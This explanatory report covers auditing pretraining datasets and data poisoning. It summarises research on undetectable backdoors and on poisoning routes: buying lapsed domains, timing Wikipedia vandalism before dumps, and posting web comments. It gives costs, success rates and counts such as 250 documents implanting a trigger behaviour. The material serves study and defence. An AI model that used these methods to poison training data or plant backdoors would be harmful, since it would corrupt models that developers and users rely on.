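# Committing to and auditing web-scale pretraining datasets

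## What a pretraining corpus is and what a commitment to it is for

A pretraining corpus is the collection of text, sometimes with images, on which a developer first trains a large AI model. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Later stages, together called post-training, train the model further on examples, preferences or rewards to make it an assistant or agent. Pretraining uses far more text than post-training, and most of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

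A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, computed so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same one. A commitment is a short published value, usually built from hashes, that binds its author to data which others can see and check later. If a developer publishes a commitment to a corpus before training starts and later shows an auditor a cleaner corpus, the auditor can detect the mismatch. How useful this is depends on what goes into the corpus and who handles it before training.

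### From a web page to a training batch

A page on a small gardening site might contain an article on pruning apple trees and a dozen comments from readers. The site owner has only partial control over the page's content, because readers wrote some of it.

The crawler comes next. It is a program that follows links and saves what it finds, and the term also covers the organisation that runs it. Much of the text in open corpora comes from the archives of Common Crawl, an American non-profit founded in 2007 that has saved over 300 billion pages. According to Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), two weeks of crawling that month collected 2.16 billion pages from 41.4 million hosts. Each release contains the raw server responses, a much smaller text-only version and an index of addresses. Even the raw responses can be incomplete, because the crawler cuts off files at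 5 mebibytes, a limit that was 1 mebibyte before March 2025, according to Common Crawl's *September 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

A curator turns crawls into a corpus, and a developer trains a model on it. One organisation can do both jobs, as the Allen Institute for AI did for its open Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the number of web documents left after each step:

| Step | Web documents |
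|---|---|
| Text of 104 Common Crawl releases, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact duplicates | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

An extraction program first strips out the gardening page's code and, as far as it can, the menus and other material around the main text. Whether the readers' comments stay in depends on the extractor. Simple rules then remove pages from blocked addresses, pages that are too short or too long, and pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases. A small classifier predicts each page's language and drops any it labels as non-English. This stage removes about 85% of documents.

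The institute then removed duplicates. It first compared hashes of the documents' text to find exact copies, then used an approximate method to group pages that differ only slightly, and kept the most recently crawled page in each group. If Common Crawl had captured the pruning article many times over the years, with a comment or two added between visits, the corpus would most likely hold only the newest version. A record that a page is in the corpus therefore needs to include the capture date. A third pass cut passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across the corpus, leaving at least one copy of each, so a document can lose a paragraph because another document also contains it.

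Two more classifiers sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics and 20 quality grades. To decide how much of each topic to use, the institute trained many very small models on different mixtures, measured their performance, and fitted a formula that predicts performance from the mixture. Within a topic, better pages can appear several times and worse ones not at all. *Olmo 3* gives an example curve that leaves out the bottom 40% of pages and includes the top 5% seven times, so our page could pass every filter and still be left out of training, or be included seven times.

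Adding academic PDFs, program code, mathematics and encyclopedias brought the pool to 9.97 billion documents and 9.31 trillion tokens. The final mix, Dolma 3 Mix, has 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages supply 76% of those tokens, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04%.

Finally, a tokeniser converts the text into tokens, and the training program packs them into batches of about 4 million tokens for the smaller Olmo 3 model and 8 million for the larger. The program updates the model's weights once per batch. A thousand-word article on apple trees takes up about one six-thousandth of one of the larger model's batches, in a run of several hundred thousand batches.

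No single party oversees this whole chain. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), site owners control what strangers can add to a page, crawling organisations and developers control what gets captured, and developers control what the filters let through. A stranger who leaves a comment has no direct control over whether it gets through these stages. An auditor is someone outside the chain, such as a regulator, a customer or a research group, who wants to check it afterwards.

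### Snapshots and lists of addresses

Common Crawl's releases are snapshots, copies of web content as it stood at one time. Wikipedia also publishes snapshots of its own content. Everyone who downloads a given snapshot should get the same bytes.

Many image datasets are instead published as lists of web addresses, each paired with data such as a caption, and every user must download the content again. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls these distributed datasets. LAION-5B, for example, consists of five billion image addresses with captions. Maintainers publish addresses because the images would fill several hundred terabytes, or because privacy or copyright law restricts redistribution. Whoever controls an address can change what it serves between time *t*, when the maintainer saw the content, and a later time *t′*, when a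 user downloads it.

A hash of a snapshot fixes the content itself, but a hash of LAION-5B's list would fix only the addresses and captions, so the images could still change. Carlini and colleagues propose that the maintainer publish a hash of every item alongside its address, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets they studied adopted their recommended checks. However, an image will fail the check even if its host has only resized or re-encoded it.

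Snapshots also preserve mistakes. If a vandal's edit is on a Wikipedia page when the page is copied, it stays in the snapshot even after a moderator removes it from the site. Hashing the snapshot only ensures that everyone has the same copy, including the vandalism.

### Poisoning

Data poisoning means placing content in a training set to change how the trained model behaves. One possible aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model acts normally on all other inputs, so a backdoor is hard to find by ordinary testing. Other poisoning needs no trigger. In one set of experiments, Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one of two competing companies by mixing text that praised it into the training data.

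Researchers measure the amount of poison in a corpus by the poison count, which is the number of poisoned documents, or the poison rate, which is their share of the corpus. (Some researchers, including Graf and colleagues, compute the rate over tokens instead.) The count and the rate can give very different impressions of the same attack. Graf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which about 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor. In a corpus the size of Dolma 3 Mix, 250 documents would be roughly one in 15 million.

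### Why certify how a model was made

Training data would matter much less if an auditor could work out from a model's weights what it will do on every input, but nobody can do this yet. Two of the leading interpretability teams have also stopped making a full understanding of models' mechanisms their main aim. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved from that long-term goal toward work that should help safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

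Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models, and that earlier pessimism came from misreading the evidence. If that's right, inspection would be much more useful, but knowing what most neurons respond to would not by itself show that no input triggers a hidden behaviour.

For some kinds of model, a search for hidden behaviour will provably fail. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on all the bank's tests, but the firm keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can get any application approved by changing a few bits of it, for example in the last digits of the sum requested.

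Their definition consists of two algorithms. *Backdoor* trains a classifier *h̃*, which outputs 1 or −1, and also produces a key. *Activate* takes any input *x* and the key, and returns a very similar input *x′* for which *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). The trigger is thus a small change computed separately for each input, whereas most poisoning experiments use a fixed phrase. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *h̃* from an honestly trained classifier.

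The strength of this result depends on what the detector can see. If it can only submit inputs and read the outputs, Goldwasser and colleagues can use digital signatures to backdoor any classifier without detection. If it also has the weights and training data, their proofs cover only certain simple models, namely networks with a single hidden layer and one standard method built on random features. The proofs also assume that particular mathematical problems are hard for any efficient algorithm. The proofs don't extend to large language models, so for those the result is better read as a reason to distrust a clean inspection than as evidence that such backdoors exist.

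Some researchers conclude that an auditor should certify how a model was made instead of relying on an examination of the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues list this among their possible remedies but acknowledge its limits. In their stronger construction, the dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from, so a perfect record of the data would reveal nothing wrong. The auditor would also have to supply those random numbers or demand proof that the trainer drew them fairly. The remedy suits a firm that only rents out computing power, but it is much harder to apply to one that also provides the expertise, as language model developers do when they choose the data and methods.

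A data record has practical uses beyond dealing with backdoors. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that an auditor who only questions a model can miss some of its capabilities. An auditor can choose better tests by knowing how much training data there was, whether it included texts on writing cyberattacks, and whether it included examples meant to make the model safer. But a developer with something to hide has good reason to hand over a false list of its training data, and rival states have little reason to trust each other's lists. A fixed record also helps an honest developer, because if someone discovers a poisoned page two years later, the record makes it possible to look up which models may have learned from it.

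People are now building such systems. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later query the committed data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes an append-only record of a training run that lets a verifier check whether a given piece of data was included or excluded. *OPEN-1B* (2026) makes the most ambitious claim. It describes a training run released with its data, recipe and full computation, so that many volunteers can each certify some of the steps. The run ends in a single hash, which the project says proves that the model was trained exactly as declared, although the declared data could still contain poison.

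### Four questions for an auditor

Suppose a developer gives an auditor a hash and a few terabytes of text, and says that the text is a certain model's pretraining corpus. That statement combines several claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Cryptography is almost enough on its own to show whether the record is fixed. If the developer published a hash of the text before training and the text still matches it, nobody has altered the text since. If the hashes are arranged in a Merkle tree, the auditor can check a single document without downloading the rest.

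A hash doesn't show that the record of where the documents came from is true, because it binds a developer to a label such as "gardening site, captured 9 October" whether or not the label is accurate. The text doesn't settle the question either. After extraction, deduplication and the removal of repeated passages, a document may no longer match any page that was ever on the web, so the auditor needs an account of the processing as well as the source. Some training text never came from a web page. For example, after the main pretraining run, the Olmo 3 developers trained on another 100 billion tokens, much of it synthetic.

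Checking whether the content is harmless requires a separate search, because a poisoned comment under the apple-tree article can have a correct address and date and a valid hash. A person or program has to look for it among billions of documents, possibly without knowing what it looks like.

Even honest records can be imprecise about which data a model was trained on. *Olmo 3* reports that the training mixes the institute released are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled, and the larger model stopped after 5.5 trillion of the 5.93 trillion tokens. To detect dishonest records, Choi and colleagues define a proof of training data, a protocol that, with high probability, an honest developer passes and a lying one fails. A verifier could retrain the whole model, but that takes as much compute as the original run. Choi and colleagues concede that checks using less compute will almost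 certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few data points. A declared corpus that left out a few hundred poisoned documents would differ by about that much.

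## How outsiders get content into a web-scraped corpus

An outsider can change a pretraining corpus only by putting content where a crawler or curator will copy it, and keeping it there until that happens. How hard this is depends on what the outsider controls and for how long. Someone who buys an abandoned domain name controls what every address on it returns for as long as they pay the fees. Vandalism on Wikipedia usually lasts only minutes before somebody undoes it. A comment on a stranger's blog may stay up for years, but its writer doesn't know whether any crawler will save the page or any developer will keep it in a dataset. Researchers have quantified all three routes without poisoning anyone's data. Evidence of mixed quality also suggests that some people are trying something similar in practice.

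### Buying the domain behind an address

Domain holders lease their names, and if they stop paying, anyone else can take over the lease. If a distributed dataset lists addresses on a lapsed domain, everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets whatever the new holder puts at those addresses. The new holder doesn't need to guess when those downloads will happen.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten image datasets was for sale in this way. They assumed a weak attacker with no inside knowledge and no power to alter the list or its captions. They looked up every domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. Then they checked which of the expired domains a registrar was offering, and worked out how many images a buyer with $1,000 could control by starting with the domains that cost least per image.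 Some of their results:

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share a buyer could control for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads per month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
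| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older datasets tend to contain more dead domains, but a new one isn't safe either. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, so some of its earliest domains had lapsed before it came out, and on the day of release $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

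These attacks matter only if people still download the datasets. To check, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. Their server answered every image request with "not found", so nobody received altered data. They counted a computer as downloading a dataset, rather than as an ordinary crawler, only if it requested at least 90% of the addresses they held, contacted all six domains, and sent at least half of its requests for images in that dataset. Over six months, more than 800 downloads passed this test, and an attacker could have poisoned every one of them. The true number is probably higher, because the test leaves out anyone who spread a download over several machines. It also leaves out people who downloaded only part of a dataset, such as one of the several smaller datasets whose addresses come almost entirely from LAION-2B-en.

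The researchers also tested whether an attacker who can't change captions can still do damage. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they picked a label, found 1,000 images that had captions containing it and were hosted on purchasable domains, and replaced them all with a single unrelated picture. This altered about one image in 400,000. They did this for ten labels and trained one image-and-text model on the result, which gave the chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of cases. With the same number of replacements, they tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reject ten harmless pictures as sexual content, and succeeded for 90% of them. These percentages are rough because each comes from ten targets in a single training run. Still, they show that an attacker can get around fixed captions by choosing addresses whose captions already suit the purpose.

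Carlini and colleagues then checked whether anyone had already carried out this attack. They searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. In CC-3M, for which they had the original files, they found one such domain with more than ten images. Its new owner was a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but that search was much weaker. Over 170 million of its images had changed within months of release, nearly all presumably for innocent reasons, and the researchers could examine only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains. Their search also ended in 2022, so it doesn't cover the period since the attack became public.

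Checking each image against a hash that the maintainer took earlier prevents outsiders from using lapsed domains to get new images into the dataset. Text corpora built from Common Crawl are less exposed even without such checks, because buying a lapsed domain can change what future crawls collect from it but not the snapshots that Common Crawl has already published.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

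People who build training sets use Wikipedia dumps, the snapshots that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes on a schedule, rather than copying the live site. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, so an edit made at a random time will rarely be in place when a snapshot captures the page. But an attacker who times the edit correctly needs to control the page only briefly, because the dump preserves the edit even after volunteers undo it.

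When Carlini and colleagues studied the process in 2022, the Wikimedia Foundation copied English Wikipedia twice a month. Each run took nearly a day, with several programs working in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in order of ID number. Anyone could estimate when a run would reach a particular article, because the order never changed, the speed was almost the same from run to run, and the foundation published each run's progress. The researchers' estimates were off by at most about an hour on average, even allowing for uncertainty in their measurements.

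The researchers also needed to know how long vandalism lasts. Adding some themselves would have been unethical, so they identified reversions in 18 months of past edits by the words editors typically use to label them. About 32% of the reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid. For each article, the researchers then combined the chance that a well-timed edit would go in before the copy was made with the chance that it would survive until then. The combined chance averaged 6.5% across all articles.

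The 6.5% figure is the average chance that a single malicious edit ends up in the dump if nobody blocks the account, not the share of Wikipedia that one person could rewrite. To get 250 poisoned articles into a dump, an attacker would on average have to vandalise nearly 4,000, and Wikipedia's administrators would very likely notice. Carlini and colleagues concede that bans and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker well below their estimate, and that they chose the best timing with hindsight. They were cautious in other ways. When they were unsure when an article had been copied, they assumed the time least favourable to the attacker, and they allowed only one attempt per article, although a determined vandal could try again.

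Many other language editions of Wikipedia were easier targets. Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 of them, and 22 had a higher rate than English. The rates ran from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A smaller edition takes less time to copy and changes less between dumps, so its timing is more predictable. The lowest figures may be misleading because edits in some editions, such as Slovak and Slovenian, are so rare that the researchers could only set a very loose lower bound.

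The same Wikipedia edit also matters more in some corpora than in others. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018, but it makes up only a tiny part of Dolma 3 Mix. For a language with little other text online, Wikipedia can still be most of the training text available to a developer. Multilingual BERT was trained only on Wikipedia, in 104 languages.

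Carlini and colleagues propose two defences, both of which force attackers to keep an edit in place for longer. The first is to copy the articles in random order over a full day, so that attackers can't tell when an article will be copied. With volunteers taking 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, the researchers estimate that this would protect 89.5% of articles, assuming attackers don't use fresh accounts to restore the edit. The second is to hold the finished copy for a while and apply any reversions that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Volunteers undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth. Neither defence does much to protect neglected articles or editions with few moderators, or to stop edits too subtle for a moderator to revert.

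The Wikimedia Foundation has since rebuilt its dumps, but apparently for other reasons. Its *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records a decision in January 2026 to publish a new set of exports alongside the old dumps and to produce both only once a month. The foundation's planning record from the year before, *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*, gives the main aims as simpler code and greater reliability. Neither record mentions a random order or a delay for moderators, though monthly publication does halve an attacker's opportunities. The new exports also come from an internal table of page contents, which the foundation refreshes every day according to its *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. An export's contents therefore depend partly on when that table last took in each page, so the 6.5% estimate, which describes the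 old process, can't be assumed to hold for the new one.

The old process also still exists. The foundation's developers say they have no plan to remove its file of current articles, which suits anyone who wants only the encyclopedia's text. The foundation's commercial arm, Wikimedia Enterprise, also offers a ready-made dataset of English and French articles for machine learning, which it updated in May 2026. A developer who tells an auditor only that a corpus contains "Wikipedia" has not said which process produced the copy. This matters because copies from different processes may have captured different vandalism.

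### Commenting on other people's pages

Wikipedia is a small target, and an attack on a list of image addresses doesn't reach most text corpora. Graf and colleagues asked whether an outsider could reach the ordinary web pages that make up most of a modern corpus, using nothing more than public comment forms. Their attacker is someone who can post comments by automated means but doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit and has no access to any developer's systems. Such an attacker can only play the odds, so they worked out what the odds are. Their method, which they call HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

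P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 release and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In a separate test, they made their own copies of pages with comments and replaced the real comments with poisoned ones averaging about 38 words. They ran these copies through the extraction program that the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3, and it kept 71.9% of the inserted comments.

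The last probability comes from the institute's filters. The rule-based filters passed 28.8% of the pages, the language filters 40.4% of what was left, and the quality classifier 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% survived overall. Removing duplicates made no difference. Pages with their original comments survived slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the poison itself added little to the losses. These filters score whole pages, and a short comment under a decent article changes the score very little. That may also be why survival didn't improve significantly when Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters.

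Multiplying the three gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, the number from the earlier backdoor experiments.

The attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments, because 96.6% of those pages have no comment section and a program can skip them. However, the remaining 3.4% includes pages where a visitor must create an account before commenting. In a separate count of comment platforms, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment sections, about 23%, let people post without an account. If that share held here, an attacker without accounts would have to go through about 820,000 pages to place the same number of comments. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which covers both page counts.

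An attacker could add comments to at most 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages, and would have to comment on every page in the crawl that has a comment section to reach that figure. That is a larger share than all of Wikipedia has in the Dolma 3 corpus, where it makes up 0.067% of the documents.

Graf and colleagues tested posting only on private copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, where the default settings accepted anonymous comments. On the open web, spam filters and moderators would remove some comments before a crawler arrived, and the 0.13% estimate doesn't account for that. The estimate also comes from a single pipeline, so other developers' filters may give different results, and large AI companies may run their own crawlers instead of using Common Crawl.

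#### Advertisements and rewritten text

Advertisers routinely pay to place text on other people's pages, but advertising fails as a way into the corpus because Common Crawl saves pages without running the program that loads the advertisements. That program runs in the reader's browser, where it holds an auction and fetches the winning advertisement. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's data and found that 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. They then reloaded 10,000 pages in a browser that did run the programs. Most of the slots filled, but 76% of them showed the advertisement in a separate frame whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. A few had text in the page itself, but none of it came from advertisers. It was either Google's automatic suggestions or stray computer code.

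Some developers now have a language model paraphrase web pages before training on them, to get cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poisoned pages by having OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite 257 to 310 of them for each of four kinds of attack. Rewriting removed about 99% of the poison meant to make a model produce gibberish or repeat its instructions. It also removed most triggers. In the attack meant to unlock harmful answers, the trigger survived on only 6.7% of pages, although the harmful content survived on 70%. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived on 65.3% of pages. Rewriting therefore seems a fairly good defence against backdoors that depend on an exact phrase, but a poor one against opinions in ordinary prose.

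#### What the comments do to a model

Once in the corpus, an attacker's text still has to change the behaviour of the model trained on it. Graf and colleagues also trained small language models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on web text mixed with known amounts of poison. The poison was short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, and they tested three such pairs. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's company than to the same sentence with the two names swapped. A neutral model would score about 50%. Afterwards they post-trained every model on ordinary chat and safety examples that contained no poison. The table shows averages over the three pairs, with poison given as a percentage of training tokens.

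| Model size | Before post-training: no poison | 0.001% poison | 0.1% poison | After post-training: no poison | 0.001% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 59.8% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.0% | 59.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

Before post-training, the effect is large, and at the lowest dose it grows with model size. Post-training removes most of it, especially in larger models. With 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest about 14%. The remaining shift in the largest model is two or three percentage points, which is too small to read much into on a test with only 20 held-out prompts per pair of companies. When the poison carried no question-and-answer labels, and so looked most like a normal comment, the largest model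 showed no effect after post-training. These results are fairly reassuring for users of finished assistants, but less so for anyone who builds directly on a pretrained model. However, all these models are tiny by current standards, and ordinary post-training may be less effective at removing a backdoor than a general preference, since the post-training examples are unlikely to contain the trigger.

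The doses are also large in absolute terms. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest dose, 0.001%, is some 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the survival test. That is 40 times the 250 documents behind the estimate of 190,000 pages. At the same survival rate, an attacker would need to try nearly eight million pages to match that dose, so the study doesn't show that 190,000 attempts would shift a model's opinion of two companies. An attacker would need to try far more pages for a corpus as large as Dolma 3 Mix if the effect depends on the share of poison rather than the count.

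Graf and colleagues propose, but don't test, several ways that developers and website owners could make this route harder to use. Developers could remove comments during text extraction or filter them separately from the main text, give less weight to pages with open comment forms, or compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added visitor text with suspicion. Website owners could require accounts or limit how fast anyone can post. Because so many of the pages run on WordPress, a change to its default settings would reach most of them. Removing comments would also discard useful discussion, which is the main value of some pages, and Graf and colleagues don't measure this loss.

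### Real attempts, and what the evidence is about

The best-known suspected attempt, by the Pravda network, uses its own websites and waits for crawlers to collect the content, rather than taking any of these three routes. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 as a coordinated system of over 190 sites spreading pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes an openly released language model, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently less to reach readers than to flood the training data of language models. The sites recycle material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources, according to Meduza (2025), a Russian news outlet in exile.

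The main evidence that the network is targeting AI is that it publishes so much and has so few readers. The technology news site The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Pulse-Z, citing the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reports that output rose from about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 to as many as 23,000. (The 2024 figure conflicts with the count of 3.6 million articles for that year, which is nearly 10,000 a day.) *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, concludes that the network almost certainly aims to shape language models' answers. That seems plausible, though the network could also be publishing masses of unread articles to raise its search engine rankings.

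Much of the public discussion about whether the effort has worked conflates two mechanisms. A chatbot can repeat a false story because the story was in its training data. It can also find the story by searching the web while answering, even if its pretraining corpus didn't contain it. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network, and the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* presents this as an effect of training data. Yet NewsGuard's own report, as Meduza quotes it, describes a strategy of infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests live search. NewsGuard's test recorded only the answers, so it can't show which mechanism produced them.

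UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, summarises a later audit published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Working from two European cities, researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to four chatbots. They found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, a much lower share than in NewsGuard's audit, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The two audits used different prompts and sets of chatbots, so the lower figure doesn't show that the problem shrank. Like NewsGuard's, this audit looked only at answers, not at training data. Where a chatbot gives a working link to a Pravda article, live search is the more likely explanation, because models are bad at reproducing exact addresses from memory.

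Establishing what is in training data requires examining the data itself. DFRLab's April 2026 audit found content in Common Crawl from the Pravda network and from Glassbridge, Google's name for a group of companies that run pro-China sites posing as independent news outlets. DFRLab also reports further signs that language models have absorbed the material. The Common Crawl finding shows that the crawler saved the pages, but most crawled pages never reach a model. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, only about one document in 80 made it from the crawl to the final training mix. The material may also enter indirectly through Wikipedia, whose dumps are included in many corpora. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) identifies Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda sites.

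FineWeb, a widely used open corpus, shows what remains after developers have filtered the crawl. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from it. In several languages with little text online, state media supplies a substantial share of all the web data, up to 17.8% for Uyghur. The articles are openly published news, so most of this isn't poisoning in the sense used here. State media also ranges from broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, to outlets under direct state control, such as RT. These shares still suggest how much of a small language's corpus a government can fill by publishing openly, and Graf and colleagues warn that deliberate poisoning would be easiest in the same languages.

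An auditor needs different checks for the two mechanisms. A complete record of a pretraining corpus would show whether it contained Pravda pages and how many, which an auditor cannot establish by questioning a chatbot. The record would not show what the chatbot will find when it searches the web later.

Developers can also block known propaganda sites. The makers of TildeOpen removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered their Russian-language data by topic. They believe they were the first to filter out propaganda in this way. But a blocklist catches only the sites on it, and the same stories circulate elsewhere. *SWARM* (2026) tested a blocklist on search results rather than training data, but the difficulty is the same. Trained coders read 2,183 results in nine languages and marked those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. The blocklist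 missed most of them, partly because many were on mainstream sites. Language models that read the text did better. The best scored 0.73 out of 1 on a measure that combines how much of the propaganda it found with how often its flags were correct. Smaller models raised too many false alarms, often because they mistook articles about a narrative for articles that endorsed it.

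## How many poisoned documents it takes to implant a behaviour

For simple behaviours, the evidence now suggests that an attacker needs a small, fixed number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the corpus. Until recently, researchers who studied pretraining expressed the amount needed as a share of the corpus. If they were right, larger corpora would be harder to poison. A share of 0.1%, for example, would be nearly 4 million documents in Dolma 3 Mix, and twice as many in a corpus twice the size. But if the number is fixed, larger corpora are easier to poison, because a larger crawl takes in more pages where the attacker can place the same few documents. There is less evidence about harmful actions by AI agents, and the attacks that have worked well used far more documents.

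### The fixed-share assumption

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to ask whether poison in pretraining data still affects a model after post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. Since an outsider wouldn't know how the developer formats conversations, the researchers borrowed the formats of five other models. They then post-trained every model on clean examples of helpful and safe answers, followed by clean preference data.

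They tested four behaviours, each in separate models:

| Implanted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training, at 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the text of its prompt, which may be private | Yes | Persisted, and above 1 billion parameters it leaked more than a hand-written attack on a clean model |
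| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Persisted |

Safety training directly opposes only the third behaviour, which may be why that behaviour didn't last. The poison still had an effect, because the trigger often made these models incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may have been too weak to learn something as complex as a coherent answer to a harmful request.

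To find the lowest poison rate that works, Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack at rates down to 0.0001%. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, which is a million tokens of poison. But every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents fell in proportion to the rate, and these experiments couldn't show which of the two mattered.

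Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could poison 0.1% of the pretraining data. They multiplied the 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of their corpus and got about 0.27%. But 6.5% isn't the share of Wikipedia that one attacker could rewrite, and the result also depends heavily on the corpus. Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of Dolma 3 Mix, so even an attacker who replaced all of it would not reach 0.1%.

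### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues held the number of poisoned documents fixed while varying the amount of clean data. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research found makes the best use of a given amount of computing power. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

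| Parameters | Training tokens (about) | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which makes eight combinations of model size and corpus size. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each of the resulting 24 configurations with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

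The behaviour was again producing gibberish after a trigger. To measure it, Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 text openings that it hadn't seen in training, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. If each token has a probability of about one in a hundred given the text before it, the perplexity is about 100. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the text was visibly degraded.

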